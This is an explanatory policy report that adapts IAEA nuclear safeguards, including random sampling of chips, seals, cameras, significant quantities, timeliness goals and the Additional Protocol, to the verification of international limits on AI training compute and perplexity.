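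Inspectors would therefore need to do more than count servers. They would need to confirm that each chip is the declared one, that nobody has altered it and that it works. The printed serial number is the easiest thing to check, but also the easiest to fake. Software can also read a number stored in the chip, but the operator controls the software on its own servers, so inspectors would want to start the machine with theirs. They could then time a standard calculation, which a dummy chip would fail and a slower chip model would take too long to finish.

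A cryptographic key, a secret number stored inside the chip, would be better evidence of identity. The chip uses the key to answer a challenge that no other chip can answer. H100s already have one, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that current chips could keep it secret from a capable state with physical access. Anyone who extracted the key could make another chip pass as the original. Inspectors would also have to disconnect the server from the network during the test, or a chip in another building could supply the answer.

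False reports of broken chips may be a bigger problem. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day, or 9,000 a year. Many of these chips would work again after a restart or repair, so fewer would need replacing. Still, an operator could record 1,000 working chips as broken and remove them. The inventory would still balance, and the extra failures would not look implausible.

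Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, because an operator can adjust the material unaccounted for to any value by inventing waste or losses that nobody verifies. Inspectors could verify chip failures if the operator kept every failed chip in a locked store until they had tested it or watched its destruction. Baker suggests that compulsory storage until the chips were unusable or obsolete could replace watching their destruction. If a chip went back to its manufacturer for repair, inspectors would need a matching receipt.

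### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to test every chip. They can choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The IAEA estimates the necessary sample with this formula:

**n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)**

Here n is the number of checks, N is the number of items, d is the number of missing or false items that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of missing all of them. For a 90 percent chance of detection, β is 0.1.

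For a site with 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are missing, the formula gives 100,000 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/1,000</sup>), or 230 checks. So few are enough because each random choice has a 1 percent chance of landing on a missing chip and a 99 percent chance of landing on one that is present. The chance that all 230 choices land on chips that are present is about 0.99<sup>230</sup>, or 10 percent.

| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 50% detection |
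|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 70 |
| 100 | 2,277 | 691 |
| 10 | 20,568 | 6,697 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 50,000 |

When the missing share is small, the number of checks needed depends mostly on that share and very little on the size of the site. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips in State Y were missing, 46 checks would be enough. At ten minutes per chip, 230 checks would take a team about five working days, and 2,277 would take more than nine weeks. Sampling is therefore much better at finding large losses than small ones. The formula does not determine how many missing chips would matter.

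The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a false chip when they test one. If they recognized only half of the false chips they tested, 230 checks would detect the loss of 1,000 chips about 68 percent of the time, and inspectors would need about 460 checks to reach 90 percent. So a quick test on many chips may be less likely to detect a loss than a thorough test on fewer. The IAEA therefore combines methods, using a rough test on most of the sample and a precise one on a small part.

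The required sample also depends on how the operator removes the chips. H100s usually come eight to a server, so inspectors might prefer to check whole servers, but the chips in one server are not independent samples. If the operator had taken one chip from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors would need to open only 29 of the site's 12,500 servers for a 90 percent chance of detecting the removal. If it had emptied 125 servers, they would need to open 229. Inspectors should plan for the second case, because a clever operator would choose it.

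Finally, the operator must not be able to predict the sample or prepare for it. Inspectors would choose the serial numbers after arriving at the site and allow little time to produce the chips. Otherwise the operator could fetch a missing chip from another site, and two data centers could show the same 1,000 chips to different teams. Inspectors could also visit both sites on the same day or seal chips after checking them. An operator might also claim that a requested chip had just left the building. To prevent this, Baker proposes a minimum period between a chip's arrival and its next shipment.

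### Baker's global estimate

In 2023, Baker used nearly the same formula to estimate that a 90 percent chance of detecting a serious violation would require between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year worldwide. The higher figure applies if a violation takes 10,000 chips running for a year, and the lower one if it takes 100,000.

Both figures also assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion chips. Baker chose this number to be very conservative, and it was far above the actual stock. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, a measure that counts a faster chip as several H100s. The stock has grown quickly since, and 50 million is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026, though nobody has counted the chips directly.

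| Assumed world stock | Checks if a violation takes 100,000 chips | Checks if a violation takes 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 58,000 | 580,000 |
| 50 million (rough figure for late 2026) | 1,150 | 11,500 |
| 15 million (start of 2026) | 345 | 3,450 |

With 50 million chips, the workload is about one-fiftieth of Baker's estimate. If a violation takes 10,000 chips, each additional million chips in the world adds only about 230 checks a year, so uncertainty about the total stock matters less than it might seem.

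Inspectors could divide these checks among countries in proportion to their chips while barely reducing the chance of detection. A country with 5 million chips would receive a tenth of the checks, or 1,150, just enough for a 90 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 of its chips were missing. The same total number of checks would therefore give roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of that size in each country, as well as in the world as a whole.

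Changing two other assumptions could considerably increase the number of checks. Baker's calculation gives inspectors a year to find the violation. If the chips could complete a forbidden training run in a month and then return to their racks, inspectors would have to repeat the sample every month, for a total of about 138,000 checks a year. The size of the violation matters even more. Under the draft treaty that requires states to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, inspectors might want to notice when 16 chips went missing. With 50 million chips in the world, they would have to check about 6.7 million, so random sampling cannot enforce a threshold that low.

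### Keeping the count valid between visits

A count is correct on the day inspectors make it but can later become outdated. To avoid recounting everything at every visit, inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that the earlier count still holds. The IAEA does this with containment, such as a sealed container that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and surveillance, usually by camera.

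Inspectors cannot examine the fuel in a running reactor, and some reactors run for 18 months between refuelings. They check the fuel when the core is open, seal the core, and accept that count until the next opening. Inspectors could likewise accept an earlier count of the chips in a server during a long training run, but only if the server stayed closed.

Technicians would often have to break seals to repair servers. If each of the 25 daily faults at a 100,000-chip site meant opening a randomly chosen server, about 6 percent of the 12,500 servers would have a broken seal after a month, and about half after a year. Replacing failed fans, power supplies and cables would break more seals. Inspectors who relied on seals alone would have to recheck several hundred servers at every monthly visit.

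Part of the answer is to seal the board that holds the eight chips instead of the rack door. A seal on the door would break whenever someone changed a cable, but one on the board would survive most repairs and break only when a technician reached the chips. It would have to leave room for cooling and cover every point of access. An intact seal on the front of a box proves little if the back comes off, so the IAEA also examines the container and how the seal is attached.

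The agency uses two kinds of seal. Passive seals are cheap, can be used only once, and carry a unique number and surface pattern that are hard to copy. Active seals contain electronics that monitor a loop, often of optical fiber, and record each time someone opens or closes it. Passive seals would suit spare chips in storage, while active seals would suit working servers because inspectors could compare the recorded openings with the operator's repair log.

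To replace a failed chip, a technician might first report the fault, then open the sealed board in view of a camera while the seal records the time. The technician would take a new chip from a locked store, scan the serial numbers of both chips, and put the failed one in a second locked store until inspectors have examined it. At their next visit, inspectors would compare the seal's record, the video and the two serial numbers, and test the new chip and a sample of the failed ones. If they found a broken seal with no matching repair, they would check that server first, although the broken seal would not prove theft.

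This routine would probably fit into normal operations, since data centers already log repairs and track spare parts. The extra work would be keeping failed chips and protecting the records from alteration. IAEA equipment encrypts its data and can prove that the data came from the right device. The agency also has its equipment assessed for weaknesses, sometimes by outside experts. Such assessments would be especially important in a data center, whose staff know a great deal about electronics.

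Cameras would monitor what seals cannot. In a paper written at MIRI, Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors either get access to the data center's security cameras or, more likely, install their own. The cameras would point at the chips to show whether anyone removed, added or modified them. Inspectors would still need the identity checks, because a camera can show that a technician opened a particular server at 3 a.m. but not whether the chip that went in was genuine.

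Countries could also jointly monitor data center exits, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union did the same at missile assembly plants, where Baker describes teams of 30 monitors who lived nearby and inspected anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. However, an H100 module fits in a backpack, while a missile needs a truck or a railcar. Unlike plutonium, chips also emit no radiation for a detector to pick up. Guards would have to search bags as well as vehicles, although a thief carrying out one bag at a time would need many trips to remove 1,000 chips.

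Scher and Thiergart rate identity checks, physical counts and cameras as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of exits within two. MIRI wrote in its 2026 summary of the paper that inspectors could begin such visits almost immediately with existing technology. These are rough estimates of technical feasibility, not trial results, but they seem reasonable because almost every part of the system already exists in nuclear plants or ordinary data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect access to be the harder problem, since states would have to let foreign inspectors and cameras into some of their most sensitive buildings.

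If the monitoring record has a gap, as it did in Iran, switching the cameras back on does not fill it, because nobody knows what happened in the meantime. Inspectors would need to recount, which would be easier for chips than for plutonium in solution, since checking a random sample of the listed chips would show within days whether many were missing. It would not show whether chips had been used for something else and then returned.

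Sampling from the register also cannot find chips that were never on it. To find these, Baker proposes separate inspections in which teams count the chips in the server rooms, read the serial numbers of some of them, search rooms that supposedly contain none, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips ahead of the search. The electricity cross-check could help too, but Scher and Thiergart rate it only moderately feasible, particularly where old and new chips share a building. In State Y, 1,000 undeclared H100s would add about 1.4 megawatts to a load of 28 megawatts, a 5 percent increase that an operator could hide by running some of the declared chips less hard.

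## How much computing power matters and how soon a violation must be found

Random sampling can show that 1,000 chips are missing from a data center, but not whether that loss is serious. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around how much material a state could use for a bomb and how quickly they should detect its loss. An AI agreement would need equivalents of both. The amount is harder to set for chips than for plutonium because the computation needed to produce a given model keeps falling.

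### The nuclear figures

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. At 4 percent enrichment, about 1.9 tonnes of reactor fuel contains 75 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost in processing, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

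The second figure depends on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods on substitute materials, and made the other parts of the bomb. It does not count time for transport or final assembly.

The timeliness goals are the target times for detecting a diversion, and they determine how often inspectors visit.

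| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

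These goals apply where the IAEA has not concluded that a state is free of secret nuclear activities. Where it has, the goals can be longer. Larrimore recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the agency set the goals in the 1970s and changed them only once in 40 years. For states with a favorable conclusion, it lengthened the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year because it assumed inspectors would probably notice secret preparations to reprocess the fuel.

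### Whether the nuclear figures are too lenient

Cochran argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are too high. He cited estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that highly capable designers could get a 20-kiloton explosion, roughly the size of the Nagasaki explosion, from 3 kg of plutonium, and a 1-kiloton explosion from 1 kg. The group wanted to cut both significant quantities about eightfold.

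Cochran also criticized the one-month goal. It is longer than the 7 to 10 days that the IAEA estimates a state needs to turn metal into weapon parts. Cochran considered that estimate realistic because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he also thought a month was too short for diplomacy, because the state would finish its weapon before the IAEA's staff could even prepare a report for its Board, let alone before the Board could report to the Security Council.

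Defenders of the 8 kg figure usually reply that it applies to a state's first, fairly simple bomb. The environmental group's own estimates partly support them. Designers with low technical capability would need about 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, and if they lost a quarter of their material in processing, they would need to start with 8 kg. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much skill inspectors should assume the designers have.

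There are also practical reasons to keep the figures. The IAEA's expert advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and a state that diverts 4 kg for a weapon still breaks its promise. A lower figure would also require more precision than the accounts can provide. The measurement error at a large reprocessing plant is 80 kg, which is already ten significant quantities and would be 80 of them if the figure were 1 kg.

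These reasons are less convincing for the one-month goal. Larrimore says the main purpose of inspection is to warn governments early enough to act, and a goal longer than the conversion time may not do that. More frequent inspections would help, but Cochran noted that limited resources and resistance from member states already kept them less frequent than the goals required.

### A significant quantity of computing

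An AI counterpart has to start from a particular violation. Suppose states have agreed to a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on any training run. An H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, or 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. Reaching the ceiling takes about 2.9 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day), which is equivalent to running 32,000 chips for 90 days or 96,000 chips for 30 days.

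Ninety days is a realistic length for a large training run. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months.

The H100 is only an example because it dates from 2022. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, is more than twice as fast with 16-bit numbers, and its speed doubles again with less precise 8-bit numbers. The last row of the table represents newer designs.

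| Chip, at 40% of maximum speed | Chip-days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 96,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 1.3 million | 14,000 | 43,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 640,000 | 7,100 | 21,000 |
| A chip ten times as fast as the H100 in the first row | 290,000 | 3,200 | 9,600 |

An agreement would have to define the quantity in operations or H100-equivalents and specify the number format, because a definition based on the number of chips would be out of date with every new product.

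A bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium whether a state diverts it in a day or over a year, but the number of chips needed for the forbidden run depends on how long the run lasts. A developer with only 8,000 H100s could complete it in a year. The chips also do not have to leave the building. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days available each year, so the run would take up 8 percent of its annual capacity. Such a violation resembles secret production at a declared enrichment plant more than the theft of material from a store.

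### Why the quantity would not stay fixed

Better bomb design reduces the plutonium needed, but physics limits how far. Nobody has found a similar lower limit for the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen almost threefold a year. If that requirement keeps falling threefold a year, a level of performance that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach today would take 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Then 3,600 H100s could reach it in 90 days, and inspectors sampling for missing chips would need about nine times as many checks.

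Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the main training run, in which it learns to predict text. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or actions, and they can let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities have risen 90 percent faster since April 2024. The timing roughly matches the rise of models that reason at length and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

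A ceiling could count reinforcement learning as part of the training run, but a violator might start from a model that someone else had trained and published. Low-enriched uranium presents a similar problem, because enriching uranium to 4 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. The IAEA therefore uses different quantities and conversion times for different starting materials. An AI agreement could likewise set a lower ceiling for further training of an existing model. A ceiling on inference would be harder to set, because a developer can get better results from a legal model by running it on more chips.

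Chips can also be reused after a violation. Eight kilograms of plutonium make one bomb, whereas 32,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run every 90 days, or about four a year.

A treaty body could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, without waiting for states to ratify each change. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, it would have to cut a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two. But it would need to know the actual rate of improvement, which developers have commercial reasons to hide, and each reduction would put more ordinary research over the threshold.

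States could instead limit how many chips anyone may hold outside inspection. Such a limit would cover training, reinforcement learning and inference. But as algorithms improve, the same number of uninspected chips would be able to do more. A thousand H100s can perform 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. Two years from now, that many operations could achieve what takes 10<sup>26</sup> today.

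A wider safety margin would make a ceiling last longer. If experts thought the danger began at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> would last about two years at a threefold annual gain, and a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> about four. But inspectors would have to watch far more harmless computing under the lower ceiling. These replies are compatible and together would probably give inspectors a usable planning figure, though it would need an expiry date, which the 8 kg figure has never had.

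### Measuring the model instead of the chips

In late 2026, developers were debating whether to limit models' ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

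Pachocki expected new transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reached about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage, which also calls for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

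On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman adopted perplexity as the suggested measure for the limits in their own proposal. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Without these details, the proposal was still far from an inspection system.

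A perplexity limit solves one problem with a ceiling on operations, because it still applies if a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity to compute for much the same reason.

METR also analyzed OpenAI's figures, which covered 13 models since GPT-3.5 and came from a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times faster. Models would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, so they could soon reach a limit that had seemed distant.

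Part of the fall may be a one-time catch-up, so the acceleration does not necessarily mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. gw suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Mowshowitz adds that the test set was small, though he doubts the sharp change is a measurement error.

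Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, and he saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of these drawbacks. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. To show how much reinforcement learning can add, Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

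Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. This suggests that a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Even for open models, it might overstate the slowdown, since developers under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

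Comparing perplexity per token between companies can also mislead. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff said such an adjustment would not be hard.

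Deliberate cheating is harder to correct. Under a cap, a developer would want its model to appear worse at prediction than it is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text containing that letter but may be very capable. Inspectors would have to obtain the real base model and test it on text they choose. By contrast, they can count chips without access to the model.

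In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that if a rule limits only the ability of finished models, researchers can keep improving their algorithms and then advance quickly when the rule ends or somebody steals the results. He prefers caps on compute, which would restrict experiments as well as finished models, though algorithms could still improve.

Other measures could track research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check these measures inside the company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder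 to measure, so ordinary ability tests are becoming less useful for this purpose.

Perplexity would therefore work better as a supplement to chip counts than as a replacement. Chip counts show where a large run is possible, and a test of the model could show whether a developer had reached a given level with fewer chips than expected. Neither would be enough alone if most new ability came from reinforcement learning.

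### Detecting a run before it ends

For a forbidden training run on existing chips, the nearest equivalent of conversion time is the length of the run. Once the run ends, the trained model is easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in 27 minutes and a 1-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. Seizing the chips after that would not recover the model, so inspectors need to find the run early enough to stop it.

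Monthly visits might be enough to catch a forbidden 90-day training run in time. If the run began just after one visit, inspectors would return on day 30, leaving governments 60 days to respond. A 30-day run, however, could begin after one visit and end before the next. If visits were unannounced and randomly timed, an operator could not plan a run to fit between them, but at an average of one visit a month, a 30-day run would still have a 37 percent chance of receiving no visit. A 90-day run would have a 14 percent chance of receiving none in its first 60 days. These figures hold only if inspectors recognize the forbidden run whenever they visit, which they could not do by counting chips alone.

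How quickly a state could finish a run depends on how many chips it can use. A million H100s could in theory perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three days, but in practice they would need longer because chips work together less efficiently as their number grows. Better algorithms also shorten runs. If they become three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 32,000 H100s 90 days today would take them ten days two years from now. A one-month detection goal would therefore be too long for the largest declared sites, and inspectors would need to monitor continuously how operators use the chips there.

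Stopping a training run early would help, but less than recovering half of a diverted stock of plutonium. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they could resume training elsewhere. Training also brings diminishing returns, so a model stopped halfway would usually have well over half the improvement of the full run.

A secret data center might give inspectors more time, because the state would have to build it first. If a violator built one in 122 days, as xAI did with Colossus, and then trained a model for 90 days, inspectors would have about seven months from the start of construction to find the site. The IAEA reasoned similarly when it lengthened its detection goal for spent fuel to a year, but only for states where it had found no sign of secret nuclear activities.

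## Finding data centers that were not declared

The IAEA assesses separately whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning its entries are true, and whether it is complete, meaning it leaves nothing out. Counting chips against a register tests only correctness. If State Y declares 20,000 chips and inspectors find all 20,000, the declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state has another 20,000 in a building it never listed.

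Comprehensive safeguards agreements have always covered both declared and undeclared nuclear material. Until 1991, however, the IAEA focused almost entirely on checking what states had declared, because its inspectors had few ways under the agreements to look for undeclared material.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research site near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel of Iraq's declared reactors, and found it all accounted for. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no right to inspect. The model agreement in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* limits routine inspections to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance, and at Tuwaitha these covered the declared fuel.

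After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and within months they uncovered a large enrichment program. According to Baker, Iraq had also planned after its invasion of Kuwait to take declared uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but it gave up when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

In its first inventory, in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant to check this. Some of the plutonium slowly turns into americium after separation, so the proportion of americium shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations over about three years. US satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared reprocessing waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both.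 North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after running an enrichment plant for years without full safeguards. Inspectors had to check whether its first inventory included everything the plant had made. They used the old operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. In March 1993 President de Klerk revealed that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. The government opened its former weapons sites to inspectors. Some discrepancies remained in the calculation, but the IAEA eventually concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have made.

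Inspectors could reconstruct South Africa's nuclear history because the government gave them records and access. In North Korea they could show that the declared inventory was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing. An AI agreement would also start with an inventory of what already existed, in this case chips that companies had been buying for years.

### Special inspections and Programme 93+2

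The IAEA could already make special inspections in such cases. INFCIRC/153 allows them when the agency considers the information it has from the state and from routine inspections inadequate. But it must first consult the state, and inspectors get access to additional places only "in agreement with the State". If the two cannot agree, the dispute can go to arbitration, or the IAEA's Board can call on the state to act at once.

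The IAEA has hardly used its power to carry out special inspections. Baker found that experts considered a special inspection appropriate only when there was already credible evidence of a violation, which makes it a poor way to find evidence. The IAEA did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

In 1993 the IAEA started a reform called Programme 93+2, which was supposed to produce proposals within two years. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the reform to the discoveries in Iraq. The agency's staff separated measures that the existing agreements already permitted from those that needed new legal authority. Some ideas were dropped, including a proposal to verify certain imports. In May 1996 the staff sent the Board a draft protocol, which a negotiating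 group called Committee 24 turned into the Model Additional Protocol. The Board approved it in May 1997.

States can choose whether to accept an Additional Protocol. If a state has not accepted one, the IAEA has too little access to know whether the state has undeclared facilities, so it does not report that there are none.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Article 2 widens the declaration from nuclear material to the activities around it. A state must report:

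- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds or controls it;
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use and a map;
- factories that make listed equipment, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges;
- uranium mines and their capacity, along with material that was exempt from normal accounting;
- exports of listed equipment, every quarter;
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

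For private research on enrichment or reprocessing, the state promises only to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the state must update most of it every May.

A dishonest state could still lie, but its lies would have to be more detailed, and Baker gives an example of how such lies can fail. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

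The protocol also gives the IAEA complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the routine inspection points. Article 4 allows it for three purposes: to check selectively that a site or other declared location has no undeclared material or activities, to resolve a question or inconsistency about the declaration, and to confirm that a closed facility is out of use. The IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify what states declare under Article 2, so it cannot, for example, visit every declared centrifuge factory each year.

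| Place | Reason for access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Selective check for undeclared activity | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared mines and stores of exempt material | Selective check for undeclared activity | Also count items and examine records of the material |
| Closed facilities | Confirm they are out of use | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
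| Declared research laboratories and equipment factories | A question or inconsistency | Look around, take samples, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other location the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency | Take samples, and look around only if these do not settle the question |

The protocol is much narrower than a right to inspect anywhere at any time, which is how people sometimes describe it. The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a site for another visit, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional cases. The state usually gets a chance to explain before the agency asks for access. Visits take place during working hours, and state officials may come along. The state can also ask for managed access, which lets it protect unrelated secrets. If it cannot provide access to a location the IAEA has named,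 it must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or in some other way.

These rules rely heavily on samples because nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors wipe a cloth over walls, floors and equipment, and a laboratory analyzes individual particles from the cloth. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows whether the uranium was enriched and how far. In 2003 inspectors sampled a workshop in Tehran that Iran had extensively refitted before letting them in. They still found particles of highly enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

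Article 9 foresees sampling across a whole region as well, but the Board must approve the method before the IAEA may ask for it.

### How inspectors enter private premises

Most large AI data centers belong to companies, so an inspection agreement would also have to work under domestic law. The United States has had an Additional Protocol in force since January 2009, and Congress wrote rules for visits under it, including section 8122 of title 22 of the US Code (reproduced by Counsel Stack).

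When the IAEA asks to visit a location, the US government must send the owner or occupant a written notice as soon as possible. The notice states the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the location, what the inspectors will do, when they will arrive, how long they expect to stay, and their names and titles. Every visit needs its own notice, and the inspectors must show credentials before they enter. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a court for a warrant, but getting one may use up much of the 24 hours.

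Inspectors may not examine data on finances, sales, prices, staff, patents or research unless the protocol itself requires it. They may examine production and shipping data. A similar law would work for an inventory of chips, since shipping records show how many arrived. It would work badly for a limit on training runs, because a list of cloud customers is sales data and a developer would surely call its training logs research data. The agreement would have to name both as open to inspection.

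### Where inspectors get their leads

Complementary access to an undeclared site is useful only if inspectors know where to ask for it. Baker examined the four states in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found no case that began mainly with the agency's own routine work. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In Iraq, inspectors were using special powers from the Security Council.

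These cases support only limited conclusions. Almost all of them involve states that had no Additional Protocol in force, so they show little about how well the Protocol's wider declarations work. The sample also leaves out any facilities that were never found. The origin of a tip can be uncertain too. Many people credit an Iranian opposition group with exposing Natanz, while some analysts argue that US intelligence had already informed the IAEA.

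Tips can also be wrong. Governments gave the IAEA documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and in March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that they were not authentic. It had also found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. An international inspectorate can make a tip more credible by checking it independently, but it cannot make governments wait for its findings.

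Relying on national intelligence services could be more awkward for AI inspections than for nuclear safeguards. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries and very capable intelligence services, so each could report on the other. Smaller states would have to trust one of the two. An inspectorate would therefore need its own sources, such as commercial satellite images and the open-source database that Krawec proposes.

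### A draft protocol for compute

Most of the Additional Protocol translates easily. This is one possible version, for an agreement that starts with a declared inventory of chips.

| Article | Nuclear rule | Draft rule for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2, research | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Government-backed research on chip design and on training across many sites |
| 2, buildings | Every building on a nuclear site | Every building on a data center's site, with its power supply |
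| 2, manufacturing | Factories for centrifuge parts and similar equipment | Factories for AI chips, their memory and AI servers |
| 2, exemptions | Exempt nuclear material | National total of chips in clusters too small to declare individually |
| 2, exports | Listed nuclear equipment, quarterly | Chips and chip-making machines, quarterly |
| 2, plans | Ten years ahead | Three years ahead, including large grid connections |
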